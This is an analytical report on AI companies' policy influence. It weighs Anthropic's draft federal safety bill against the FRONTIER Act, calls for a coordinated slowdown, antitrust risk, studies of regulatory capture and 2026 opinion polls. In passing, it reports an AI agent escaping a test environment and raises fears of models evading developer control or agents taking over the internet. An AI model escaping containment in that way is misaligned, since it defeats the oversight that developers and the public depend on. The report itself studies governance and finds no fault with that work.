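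A company can support a light rule to prevent a heavier one. A legislature that has just passed a disclosure law may feel that it has dealt with the problem, and the company can point to that law when somebody proposes compulsory tests. The best way to detect this is to look at what a company does while a heavier bill still has a chance. Anthropic told Newsom in August 2024 that SB 1047 would probably do more good than harm, which a company would not write if its only aim was to stop the bill. OpenAI has no comparable defence in its record before 2026, because it opposed SB 1047 and then asked for a substitute for California's lighter bill.

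## Rules the companies proposed themselves

A company that writes the rules itself decides what to include and what to leave out, rather than only accepting or resisting what is in somebody else's bill.

The frontier labs first proposed rules as a group on 26 July 2023, when Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and shared good practice. The day before, Amodei had told the Senate that new models should pass safety tests. Only companies that built frontier models could join the forum, which could not punish members that ignored its advice. It also imposed nothing on competitors, so it was not a barrier to entry.

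By 2026 Anthropic wanted legislation. In June, Amodei complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was advancing far faster than political institutions could act, and the company published a policy framework. Its staff then turned it into a draft bill and showed it to a few congressional offices. When *Politico* published the confidential text in October, a spokesperson called its contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

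### When the government could block a model

Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. Going by *Politico*'s summary of the list, a chemical weapon would not count.

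The figures come from California's SB 53, where they define the disasters that a company's published safety framework has to address. Anthropic's draft instead uses them to set the point at which officials may act. An official would have to show that a disaster was imminent, whereas a company can plan for one that is years away.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 illustrates the difficulty. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledged that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. But he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of AI agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A judge could believe all of this and still find that the model at issue posed no imminent risk, because the danger would come from its successor.

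The Commerce Department could not block a model on its own authority. It would need an order from a federal judge, and it would have to argue for one independently of anything an evaluator had found. No other agency or official could suspend a model, according to Stanciuc. Hashim reported that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 1047, pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

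Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model before the two sides had settled their dispute, whereas under Anthropic's draft the model would stay available until then. Which is better depends on how often officials would be wrong and how bad the disasters could be. Suppose officials are right one time in ten and a mistaken suspension costs $2 billion. If a correct suspension prevents $50 billion of damage, suspending early saves an average of $5 billion and costs an average of $1.8 billion. If it prevents only $1 billion, the bottom of the draft's range, the average saving falls to $100 million for the same cost. People who expect catastrophes, as Anthropic says it does, therefore have reason to want a quick suspension.

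### Who would check the labs

The draft would require independent evaluators to examine each lab and its models periodically, and to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finding an imminent risk. The labs could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. This arrangement is not unusual, although it drew attention. Companies pay the accountants who audit them, and the FRONTIER Act would also have the largest labs hire their own inspectors.

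More importantly, the FRONTIER Act would license the inspectors, while Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that self-certified evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The ban on paying for results would not prevent this, because every evaluator knows that a lab that dislikes its report can hire a more agreeable evaluator next time.

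Both bills would override state laws aimed at frontier AI, such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Anthropic's draft would go further and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order against a model than it is under existing law. The draft would also give the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators or define what makes a model safe, so only Congress could strengthen the rules later.

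| Question | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who inspects the largest labs? | Evaluators who register and certify themselves | Organisations licensed by the Commerce Department |
| Who can stop a model? | A federal court, if the Commerce Department proves its case | The Secretary of Commerce, for 45 days and then 90 at a time |
| What happens to state law? | Overrides rules on frontier AI and bars states from suspending models over catastrophic risk | Overrides rules on catastrophic risk |
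| Can officials update the rules? | Not the standards for evaluators or for safe models | Review every two years, but thresholds can only rise |

Hashim judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act overall, but better on companies' security, models that escape containment and AI that automates AI research. Those are serious dangers, and a lab that cared only about avoiding supervision could have left them out.

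### How Anthropic answered

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied to the critics at length. Mowshowitz (2026) reproduced and disputed his answers in a newsletter essay, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino promised to revise the wording on preemption to make clear that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a lab's ability to shut down a model. He accepted that it was probably time to reconsider the harm thresholds.

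He conceded less about the courts. He argued that the power to halt a model was substantial and that the law should guard against its abuse, without setting the burden of proof so high that nobody ever used the power. He compared the procedure with the one used in urgent cases of chemical risk or danger at work. Mowshowitz replied that even in workplace cases a court can issue a temporary order without first notifying the employer, and that losing control of an AI system might be irreversible.

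Anthropic had good reason to worry about abuse. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* noted that the administration had withdrawn public access to Fable earlier that year, and that the company was fighting the Pentagon in court over being blacklisted as a supply chain risk. Hashim attributed the draft to a company "targeted by a capricious executive branch" that was now protecting itself. Mowshowitz similarly thought that Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than it feared a government too weak to enforce rules against everyone. Such treatment makes a demand for judicial review reasonable, but it does not explain why the evaluators should have no standards to meet.

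Amodei first responded in late November, writing that a federal bill should be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. He also wanted companies to remain liable for harm even if they had complied with AI legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed strongly on both points. On 7 December, Amodei said that he had not read the draft. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, he explained that congressional offices had asked for legislative language, that his team had gone beyond its task by producing a complete document, and that the language on preemption was too broad.

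This account may well be true, but it fits poorly with the spokesperson's statement in October that Congress should act on these policies. It also mainly concerns Amodei's sincerity. A legislator who received the draft could not have known that Amodei had not read it.

### Which kind of capture the draft would fit

The text looks much more like corrosive capture than an attempt to build an entry barrier. A lab that wanted to burden its rivals would have asked for expensive tests and strict inspectors, but undemanding audits are cheap for a challenger as well as for Anthropic. The $500 million revenue test would also spare most young companies. Some social media users asked whether Anthropic's strategy would disadvantage open-source developers, and a rule on frontier models might do so.

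How corrosive Anthropic's draft was depends on what it is compared with. It would have required outside evaluation, which SB 53 does not. But it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act in the provisions that matter most in an emergency, and Calvin thought one of those provisions was weaker than existing law. The timing also counts against Anthropic, because a stricter bill was already before the House when the company circulated its draft. Hashim feared that passing the weaker bill would end the demand for a stronger one. But by Carpenter and Moss's standard, this was at most an attempt at capture, since Congress had not adopted the text and critics had already persuaded Anthropic to change part of it.

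### The calls for a joint slowdown

While the draft circulated, the labs were also asking for a more ambitious step, pacing the development of AI. By July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI and other companies had backed a call for this. Altman said that month that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so society could prepare for new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

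Amodei's September essay proposed a three-part plan. Each lab would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Democratic governments would also seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first part at once, whatever other labs did. Amodei said that limiting the rate of progress did not mean halting training. He also said that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling later ones.

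OpenAI then called for international technical standards, and Altman repeated this call to the United Nations Security Council. On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and set speed limits on AI that builds its own successors. Amodei still called a complete stop infeasible and undesirable.

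Hours later Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Each limit could rise once a lab had shown that its safeguards were adequate. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported their argument that without shared rules the cautious labs would be left behind.

### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

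That argument describes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by competing, though both would prefer to hold back together. But companies that fix prices or limit production face the same dilemma. Suppose two labs each make a profit of $10 billion a year while they race. If both slow down, each saves $3 billion on training and loses no customers, but if only one does, it loses customers to the other.

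| One lab's profit | Other lab races | Other lab slows down |
|---|---|---|
| It races | $10 billion | $15 billion |
| It slows down | $6 billion | $13 billion |

Both labs would welcome a binding agreement that raised their profits from $10 billion to $13 billion, even if neither believed that AI was dangerous. Their customers would pay for the increase and wait longer for better models. So a lab's offer to slow down if everyone else does is weak evidence that it fears AI. In this example, a lab that slowed down alone would give up $4 billion, which it would not do if it saw no danger.

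Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts usually apply the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. But they normally treat agreements to fix prices or limit output as illegal per se, without considering the companies' reasons. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) warns that courts might treat a joint pause the same way because, in form, it is an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

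The labs could lose even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". AI companies might persuade a court that catastrophe is different because most of the people at risk are not their customers. But a company's lawyers would have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, and suits by state attorneys general that a friendly federal government could not stop.

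The legal risk of a pause depends on how it is arranged. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a lab stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, other labs pause work on similar models, and everyone resumes once the danger is under control. If each lab decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement to prosecute. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend, although one lab's failed test still delays another lab's product. A formal agreement among the labs is the most likely to work, because its promises, checks and penalties keep everyone to it, but it also carries the most legal risk, because those terms would prove to a court that the agreement existed.

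### What an exemption would permit

An exemption from antitrust law would let labs make such an agreement without that threat. Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, had pursued the idea before Amodei's essay appeared. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill. The companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broader exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

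If an exemption covered only warnings and test results, the labs could tell one another about a dangerous flaw and still compete for customers, but a broad exemption could let them decide together when to release a better model to the public. Hanley and Rao took the harshest view of the request. In their Washington Monthly article, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), they called it a "ruse" and set out another way to structure safety talks.

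Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. A lab could, for example, describe a planned agreement to the Justice Department and ask whether the department would sue. One expert recalled "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Such standards can raise rivals' costs in the way Salop and Scheffman described.

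Felstead prefers a law that requires every frontier developer to stop when a model passes a specified capability threshold. Companies that obey such a law are not conspiring, so they need no exemption. One of the Chamber's experts, who was less sympathetic to the companies, reached a similar conclusion, arguing that the major developers had already shown that they would not protect the public without regulation. Amodei had also written that some forms of coordination would need government support.

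### The companies' case and the costs they accepted

The labs can point to delays they imposed on themselves. OpenAI paused training after the Hugging Face break-in. In September it again paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a test environment, which OpenAI said came "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic postponed the main training run of its next model from November to January. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reported that the delay would last at least six weeks and that Amodei wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend.

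These delays are better evidence of sincerity than any call for a joint slowdown, because competitors were free to carry on. Anthropic's is more persuasive because Amodei said no particular security incident had prompted it, whereas OpenAI acted after accidents that would have embarrassed it if it had continued. Neither company has published what its delay cost, and six weeks is a short delay.

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones. Amodei had earlier called for 60 days, and he acknowledged the difference. Readers could take the gap as evidence that competition limits how cautious a lab can be, or as a reason to distrust the company, which asked everyone to accept a wait more than four times as long as its own.

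The planned share listings also drew suspicion. Dave Karpf, a frequent critic of technology executives' manifestos, granted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely. But he noted that Anthropic was leading the race, had been profitable for two quarters in a row and was preparing to offer its shares to the public. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he added that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the offering.

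A warning might help to sell shares by implying that the product is immensely powerful. It might also put investors off, since a company that asks the government to slow it down gives them reason to expect later products and stricter rules. An Anthropic spokesperson told ABC News that the company had been calling for regulation for several years. This is true, and it makes the listing less likely to have been the original reason. The listing could still have influenced when the company spoke and how forcefully.

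### Telling a safety agreement from a cartel

The charge that the labs want a cartel describes a different harm from the administration's phrase "moat-digging", because members of a cartel restrain one another while a moat keeps other companies out. An agreement that slowed only the leading labs would be a poor moat, since challengers would have a chance to catch up. It would become a moat if it bound challengers to the same limits, though a safety agreement might fail to prevent the disaster without them. Motives are hard to establish, but the terms of an agreement can show whether it is more like a cartel or a moat.

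Someone outside the industry should be able to punish a lab that breaks the agreement. Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Karpf objected that bank supervisors are effective only because serious government penalties back them up. Evaluators who only report what they see cannot stop a lab, although they can make cheating harder to hide. Amodei did ask governments to require the same access at other companies. Altman and Brockman did not specify in their post who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

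A new company should also be able to learn the rules in advance, pass the same tests as the established labs and then compete freely. If existing members can vote on whether it is safe enough, they have an obvious reason to vote no. The same problem can arise less visibly if exceeding a limit requires safeguards that only the leaders have. Publishing those safeguards, or letting others use them cheaply, would reduce the problem. Amodei says he wants competitors to adopt Anthropic's safety methods, which is encouraging, but an agreement would have to require this.

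The effect on competition also depends on whether a rule limits how capable a model may be or how fast it may improve. Suppose the leading lab scores 100 on some measure of capability, a challenger scores 80, and each improves by 20 points a year. If no lab may exceed 120, the leader must stop after a year and the challenger catches up a year later. If instead no lab may improve by more than 10 points a year, the leader stays 20 points ahead for as long as the rule lasts. A uniform speed limit therefore favors the leader more than a cap on capability does, at least until somebody raises the cap.

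Altman and Brockman proposed a limit on capability, while Amodei has emphasised limiting the speed of development. Amodei also wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". That is a sensible way to persuade companies and politicians to accept a slowdown, but a member of a cartel would also hope to keep its commercial advantage. A speed limit could avoid protecting the leading companies from competition by applying only to the most capable models, so that challengers could keep improving theirs until they caught up.

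Any such limit needs a measure that the labs cannot easily evade. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and better models have lower scores. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed the measure a week earlier and published the company's own scores, according to Constantin. But labs also use reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks and can make it more capable without lowering its perplexity. A lab that was good at reinforcement learning could then keep building more capable models within the limit, while a rival that depended on better text prediction would have to stop.

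## Interviews and document studies of industry influence

Letters, bills and leaked drafts show what AI companies asked for in writing, but companies also exert influence through dinners, research grants and private meetings, which leave fewer records. Researchers have tried to study the whole process by interviewing people who work on AI policy, classifying news reports and counting the sources that companies cite to regulators.

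### What experts saw in early 2024

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with current and former congressional staff, academics, think-tank researchers, grantmakers and four European groups or individuals. They did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. They found people through lists of experts, web searches and referrals, so the sample was not random.

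The lead author showed interviewees a table of ways in which an industry can influence policy and asked which were most relevant to AI. Two colleagues then coded the transcripts independently. Six channels came up most often:

| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | An example the interviewees gave |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would lose a race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners |
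| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university laboratories |
| Information management | 9 | Disclosing less about GPT-4 than about earlier models |
| Status | 7 | Treating people who build AI as the only real experts |
| Media capture | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles |

These numbers show in how many interviews the interviewee treated a channel as important, not how much the channel changed policy. The table may also have prompted some answers. Public records do support what the interviewees said about the amount of lobbying, since industry had hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023.

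Most interviewees feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none at all. Some worried instead about skewed rules that favored some goals at the expense of others. The interviewees named 14 goals for AI regulation, so they could disagree about whether a given rule was skewed. Most did not think that industry had already captured American policy.

Only three interviewees discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted that it mattered. A think-tank executive said that developers were not seeking regulatory moats because they had not yet commercialised their products. That reason is out of date, since Anthropic had been profitable for two quarters by the autumn of 2026. An economist said that the idea of regulatory barriers to entry did not apply to "billion-dollar training runs". That argument has become stronger as training costs have risen.

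A former congressional staffer said that large companies might want the law to require what they already do, which would cost them little and create something like an entry barrier by forcing competitors to match them. SB 53 and the RAISE Act later imposed requirements of this kind on large developers.

In the interviews, a researcher at a technical organisation also described some companies playing down AI's dangers, the opposite of what they are accused of. According to the researcher, executives who opposed regulation dismissed outside experts as outdated and claimed that engineers who really understood AI were not worried about it. This does not describe Altman or Amodei, but companies can also use their expertise to make AI seem safe.

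These findings describe early 2024, before California's legislature passed SB 1047 and before the fight over preemption. Four experts called donations and gifts an important channel of industry influence, and another expected them to become one. Experts interviewed today would probably rank donations higher, because Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president and Anthropic have all since funded political groups.

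### A hundred news articles

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for signs of capture in news articles. They listed 27 "mechanisms" of capture, from lobbying and bribery to sponsoring conferences, and tested the list on 25 articles chosen at random from 100 that team members had collected. They then applied it to 75 Reuters articles from the months around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations over the European AI Act.

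The study found 249 instances of the mechanisms, 79 in the first set and 170 in the Reuters articles. Only 11 articles contained none. The most common were attempts to shape public debate and "elusion of law", the study's term for breaches or strained interpretations of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law.

Not all of the 249 cases are regulatory capture. A company that ignores copyright law may do serious harm, but it has not changed the law or won over a regulator, which Carpenter and Moss would require. Birhane and colleagues write that they do not try to measure the extent of capture. Choosing the categories also required much judgement. Two people read each article separately, and they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled the differences by discussion.

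The choice of articles made a large difference. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first set but 3% of the Reuters articles, and the revolving door between government and industry appeared in 24% and 5%, respectively. The first set came from people who had been meeting weekly to discuss regulatory capture, which probably explains why they had collected articles about lobbyists. Reuters may also report less of what happens in private. Neither lobbying percentage is a good estimate of how often AI companies lobby.

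The coders also recorded the arguments people used to justify industry's position, and found at least one in 49 articles. Birhane and colleagues grouped these arguments into 11 narratives. The most common, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15. Appeals to the national interest came third and competitiveness fourth, with 12.

None of the study's 11 narratives concerns safety, catastrophe or extinction, even though the first group of Reuters articles covered the months around the Bletchley Park summit, when talk of catastrophic risk was at its peak. If companies were mainly using fear to obtain favourable rules, one would expect some sign of it in those articles.

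However, the method may have missed some of it. Reuters articles entered the final sample only if their headlines contained at least one of 17 terms, which included "OpenAI", "Musk", "antitrust" and "rule" but not "safety", "risk" or "Anthropic". The coders were also looking for justifications of capture, and most of the mechanisms on their list describe ways to weaken, evade or oppose rules. No mechanism specifically covers a company that asks for stricter rules to burden its rivals. The nearest are "ethics washing", which includes posing as a guardian of safety without meaningful action, and "hyping technologies". A coder who read about Altman's call for licences could have filed it under lobbying and recorded no narrative.

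The authors want policymakers to treat the industry's influence as an emergency, and they discuss how the public can resist it. They had no reason to spare the companies an embarrassing finding, which makes the narrative's absence a little more informative. But people who fear weak regulation will tend to design a list that detects it.

### Safety techniques as an argument against rules

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that companies use AI safety to hold off regulators. This is quite different from the accusation that Andreessen and others made, because the "safety" that Yew and Judge discuss is technical work, such as testing models and training them to behave well, and they say very little about warnings of catastrophe. Both were affiliated with the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which works on AI safety.

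Yew and Judge start from a 2003 argument by the legal scholar Tim Wu. Wu observed that the designers of file-sharing networks had built them in ways that made copyright law hard to enforce. He called this avoidance and distinguished it from change, in which a company gets a more favourable law, usually by lobbying. Yew and Judge add that technology can also help a company change the law.

Their examples of avoidance mostly concern data. In 2018 Google and Mastercard agreed to match encrypted records so Google could learn whether people who saw an online advertisement later bought something in a shop. The encryption protected customers' identities and also let Google argue that it never saw personally identifiable information, which is what privacy laws usually cover.

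Yew and Judge's most relevant example of change is evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do. The labs describe these tests as rigorous and have promised to add safeguards if they show that a model has reached a dangerous level of capability. But when governments consider binding rules, the same companies stress that the tests are immature. Anthropic wrote of SB 1047 that the "nascency" of the science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early", and OpenAI had called such tests "nascent" in 2023. Yew and Judge describe a loop in which the tests' immaturity justifies more research, the research makes voluntary promises look respectable, and legislation is delayed.

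The two positions are compatible. A test can be good enough to guide a company's own decisions but too unreliable to base a fine on. A company that wanted to delay regulation would say this, and so would one that honestly believed it. Yew and Judge offer no way to tell these companies apart, and they do not claim that the techniques fail to protect anyone.

Later events fit their argument only partly. Voluntary safety frameworks did not prevent legislation in California and New York, which both passed laws requiring large developers to publish such frameworks. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues had worried that the companies' announcements would "essentially" set the agenda for regulation, which is closer to what happened. This weakened the law if legislators would otherwise have demanded more, but not if they would otherwise have passed nothing.

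Yew and Judge also treat requests for open-source exemptions as attempts to escape regulation. In 2021 Google asked the European Union to leave open-source software out of the AI Act, and the final text contains an exemption. The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, later asked for open-source exceptions to SB 1047. Howard and the venture investors would say that a law without such exceptions protects the companies that keep their models closed. One critic can therefore see an exemption as corrosive capture while another sees it as a defence against entry-barrier capture. Deciding between these views requires judging how dangerous open models are, which can't be done by studying lobbying.

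Yew and Judge chose their cases to illustrate an argument and did not sample or count anything. The cases show that safety work can be useful to a company that wants lighter rules, but not how often companies use it that way.

### Who brings evidence to regulators

When a US federal agency proposes a rule or asks for information, anyone may send a written comment. Some scholars fear that companies can use this process for "information capture", which means overwhelming officials with technical material that only the companies understand. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this idea by counting the sources that commenters cite.

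The researchers collected 13,698 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests about AI. They removed comments shorter than two pages, duplicates from mass campaigns and some other files, which left 2,664. A language model then extracted the citations. In a set of documents that the researchers had marked by hand, the model found between 81% and 90% of the citations they had identified, depending on the format.

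Businesses turned out to cite less than every other kind of organisation. For comments of equal length, the study estimated these rates:

| Commenter | Citations relative to businesses |
|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 times |
| Civil society organisations | 2.3 times |
| Government bodies | 2.2 times |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 times |
| Individuals | 0.6 times |

Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did, and businesses mostly cited websites. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did, so companies may leave formal arguments to the associations that represent them.

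Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. That is reasonable within limits, but citations are an odd measure of an information advantage, because a lab that describes its own unpublished tests has nothing to cite. In nine of the 2024 interviews, interviewees raised the opposite worry, that companies withhold what they know, and a company that withholds information would also cite few sources.

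The researchers also looked at how often commenters cited their own organisations' work. About half of the business comments did so at least once, a rate not reliably different from that of other commenters. Thirty-eight commenters, including 13 civil society organisations and nine universities, accounted for 55% of all such citations. The paper's discussion describes businesses as the commenters who most often refer to their own research, but its figures show that 40% of the research works universities cited were their own, compared with 16% for businesses. Businesses' citations to their own research were more often to preprints, papers that had not yet passed peer review (64%, compared with 39% for universities).

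The paper calls civil society groups "honest brokers" because they cite many kinds of source, and businesses "issue advocates" because they cite few. This evidence is too weak to support the labels, because an advocate can cite fifty papers that all support one policy, and the study did not record what each citation was for.

The study is less informative about frontier labs and their critics, because its business category covers every kind of company that commented and its civil society category combines AI safety groups with consumer and civil rights groups. It therefore cannot show whether independent advocates rely on the labs' research, which would have helped test the claim that those advocates serve the labs.

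### Which form of capture the studies found

| Study | Material | Form of capture described | What it found about warnings of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | 17 interviews, 2024 | Mainly corrosive | Some executives who opposed rules played down the danger |
| Birhane and colleagues | 100 news articles, mostly 2023–25 | Mainly corrosive | No narrative about safety or extinction |
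| Yew and Judge | Selected cases | Corrosive | Concerns safety techniques, not warnings |
| Tran and colleagues | 2,664 public comments | Little sign of information capture through comments alone | Did not code for them |

The first three studies and Leach's study of the Senate hearings mostly describe companies that want fewer or weaker rules. This matches how OpenAI, Google and Meta responded to most of the bills legislators wrote. It counts against the idea that the industry as a whole has been seeking strict regulation to keep out competitors.

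The studies' agreement is weaker evidence than four independent findings would be, because all the studies in the table cite the same 2021 paper, which compares the technology industry's influence on universities with that of tobacco companies, which wanted weak rules. The samples also favour the view that industry wants weak rules. Wei and colleagues list no investors or start-up founders among their interviewees, the people who most often complain about entry barriers. A researcher who interviewed 17 founders of open-source companies would probably hear much more about licences and much less about weak enforcement. The founders would not necessarily be right, but a count of opinions depends heavily on who is interviewed.

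Studying the industry as a whole also hides differences between companies. If Meta, Google and hundreds of smaller firms oppose a rule while one lab privately hopes it will hurt those competitors, an industry-wide study will find corrosive capture and miss that lab's motive. To rule out an entry-barrier strategy at OpenAI or Anthropic, researchers would need evidence about that particular company.

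### What would have happened without the companies

None of these studies measures how much industry influence changed policy. Suppose a company asks for ten changes to a bill and gets six. If legislators would have made five of them anyway, because universities and start-ups had asked for the same things, the company's influence amounts to one change. An interviewee can guess that number, but news reports seldom include it, and a count of citations doesn't measure it. Tran and colleagues could not test for influence at all, because many of the proposals in their sample had not yet led to a regulation.

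Researchers have come closer to measuring industry influence outside AI. Tran and colleagues cite a study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a public comment, it did not change the binding text. Agencies often cited comments from well-resourced groups and then rejected them, perhaps to protect the rule from a legal challenge, so being cited is evidently a poor measure of influence. Even when an agency does change a rule after a company comments, somebody else may have persuaded it.

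The history of SB 1047 is more promising, because Anthropic's requests and the legislature's amendments are dated and can be compared line by line. But start-ups had also objected to the pricing provision that Anthropic wanted removed. A better test would compare similar bills in states where the companies lobbied hard and states where they did not. However, companies choose where to lobby, and they presumably lobby hardest on the bills that threaten them most.

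Experts named agenda-setting more than any other channel of influence, but it is the hardest to test. If a company persuades legislators that a subject is not worth their time, nobody drafts a bill, so there is no text to compare. It is also hard to test whether the labs' warnings set the agenda. Altman's testimony may have put licensing on the Senate's agenda in 2023, but others at the hearing also favoured licences and might have raised the idea even if no lab had.

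## Whether company warnings are believed, and what happened to independent advocates

If people think AI companies warn of catastrophe for profit, they may also stop believing independent advocates who give the same warning. Pollsters have often asked the public about AI but rarely about this, and hardly anyone has asked legislators.

### What the autumn 2026 polls asked

On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the frontier labs of "gambling with our lives", Axios reported. Amodei published his essay on pacing four days later. Three polls followed. Public First, a London polling firm, surveyed 2,064 American adults online for *Politico* on 13–15 September, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Quinnipiac University Poll published *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*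 (2026) on 30 September. The Associated Press and the research centre NORC released the third poll on 8 October, as reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

| Poll | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Politico | Risk that advanced AI will eventually destroy humanity | 17% "almost certain", 20% "significant", 26% moderate |
| Politico | Why AI leaders warn that AI could kill humanity | About half: they genuinely believe it; 26%: marketing |
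| Quinnipiac | Concern that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |
| Quinnipiac | Trust in the leaders of AI companies | 3% a lot, 21% some, 29% not so much, 45% none |
| AP-NORC | Speed of AI development | 64% "too fast", 27% "about right", 8% "too slow" |

A fourth poll, in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and that most want to slow AI development but not stop it.

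Many Americans evidently take the danger seriously without trusting AI company leaders such as Altman and Amodei. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% were concerned about human survival and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so at least 47% of respondents held both views.

That distrust does not seem to turn people against regulation either. Quinnipiac found that 86% favoured requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". By the same arithmetic, at least 60% of Americans support such standards and also distrust the companies' leaders. Someone who doubts a company's honesty has more reason to want an outsider to check its work. Suspicion can lead people to ask for stricter rules just as easily as it can lead them to reject the rules, the outcome that investors who accuse the labs of fear-mongering hope for.

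### Why people think the companies warn

Of the four polls, only Politico's has a reported result on why the companies give warnings. Roughly twice as many people thought AI leaders believed their own warnings as thought they were marketing their products. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, called the sceptics "a loud minority".

However, the poll measured only the general claim that the warnings are self-interested, not the accusation of regulatory capture. Neither of the reported answers mentions rivals or regulation, and a person can think Altman exaggerates to impress customers without thinking he wants a licence to keep rivals out. About a quarter of the respondents gave some other answer or none, and some of them may have had regulatory capture in mind.

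The question also forced a choice that many people might not have wanted to make, since an executive can believe in a danger and also notice that talking about it helps to raise money. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America*, published in March 2026, argued that calling AI immensely powerful "reinforces the idea that only a few companies can build it safely", which helps with fundraising but frightens consumers. Several chief executives privately told Axios that they feared a movement to ban AI. The warnings therefore also harm the companies' business, which may help to explain why so many people accept them as sincere.

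Questions about trust are also hard to interpret because they are so broad. YouGov asked one such question in November, *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI* (2026). Someone who answers "not at all" may think the leaders of AI companies lie about the danger, or may think they tell the truth about it but will keep developing AI anyway.

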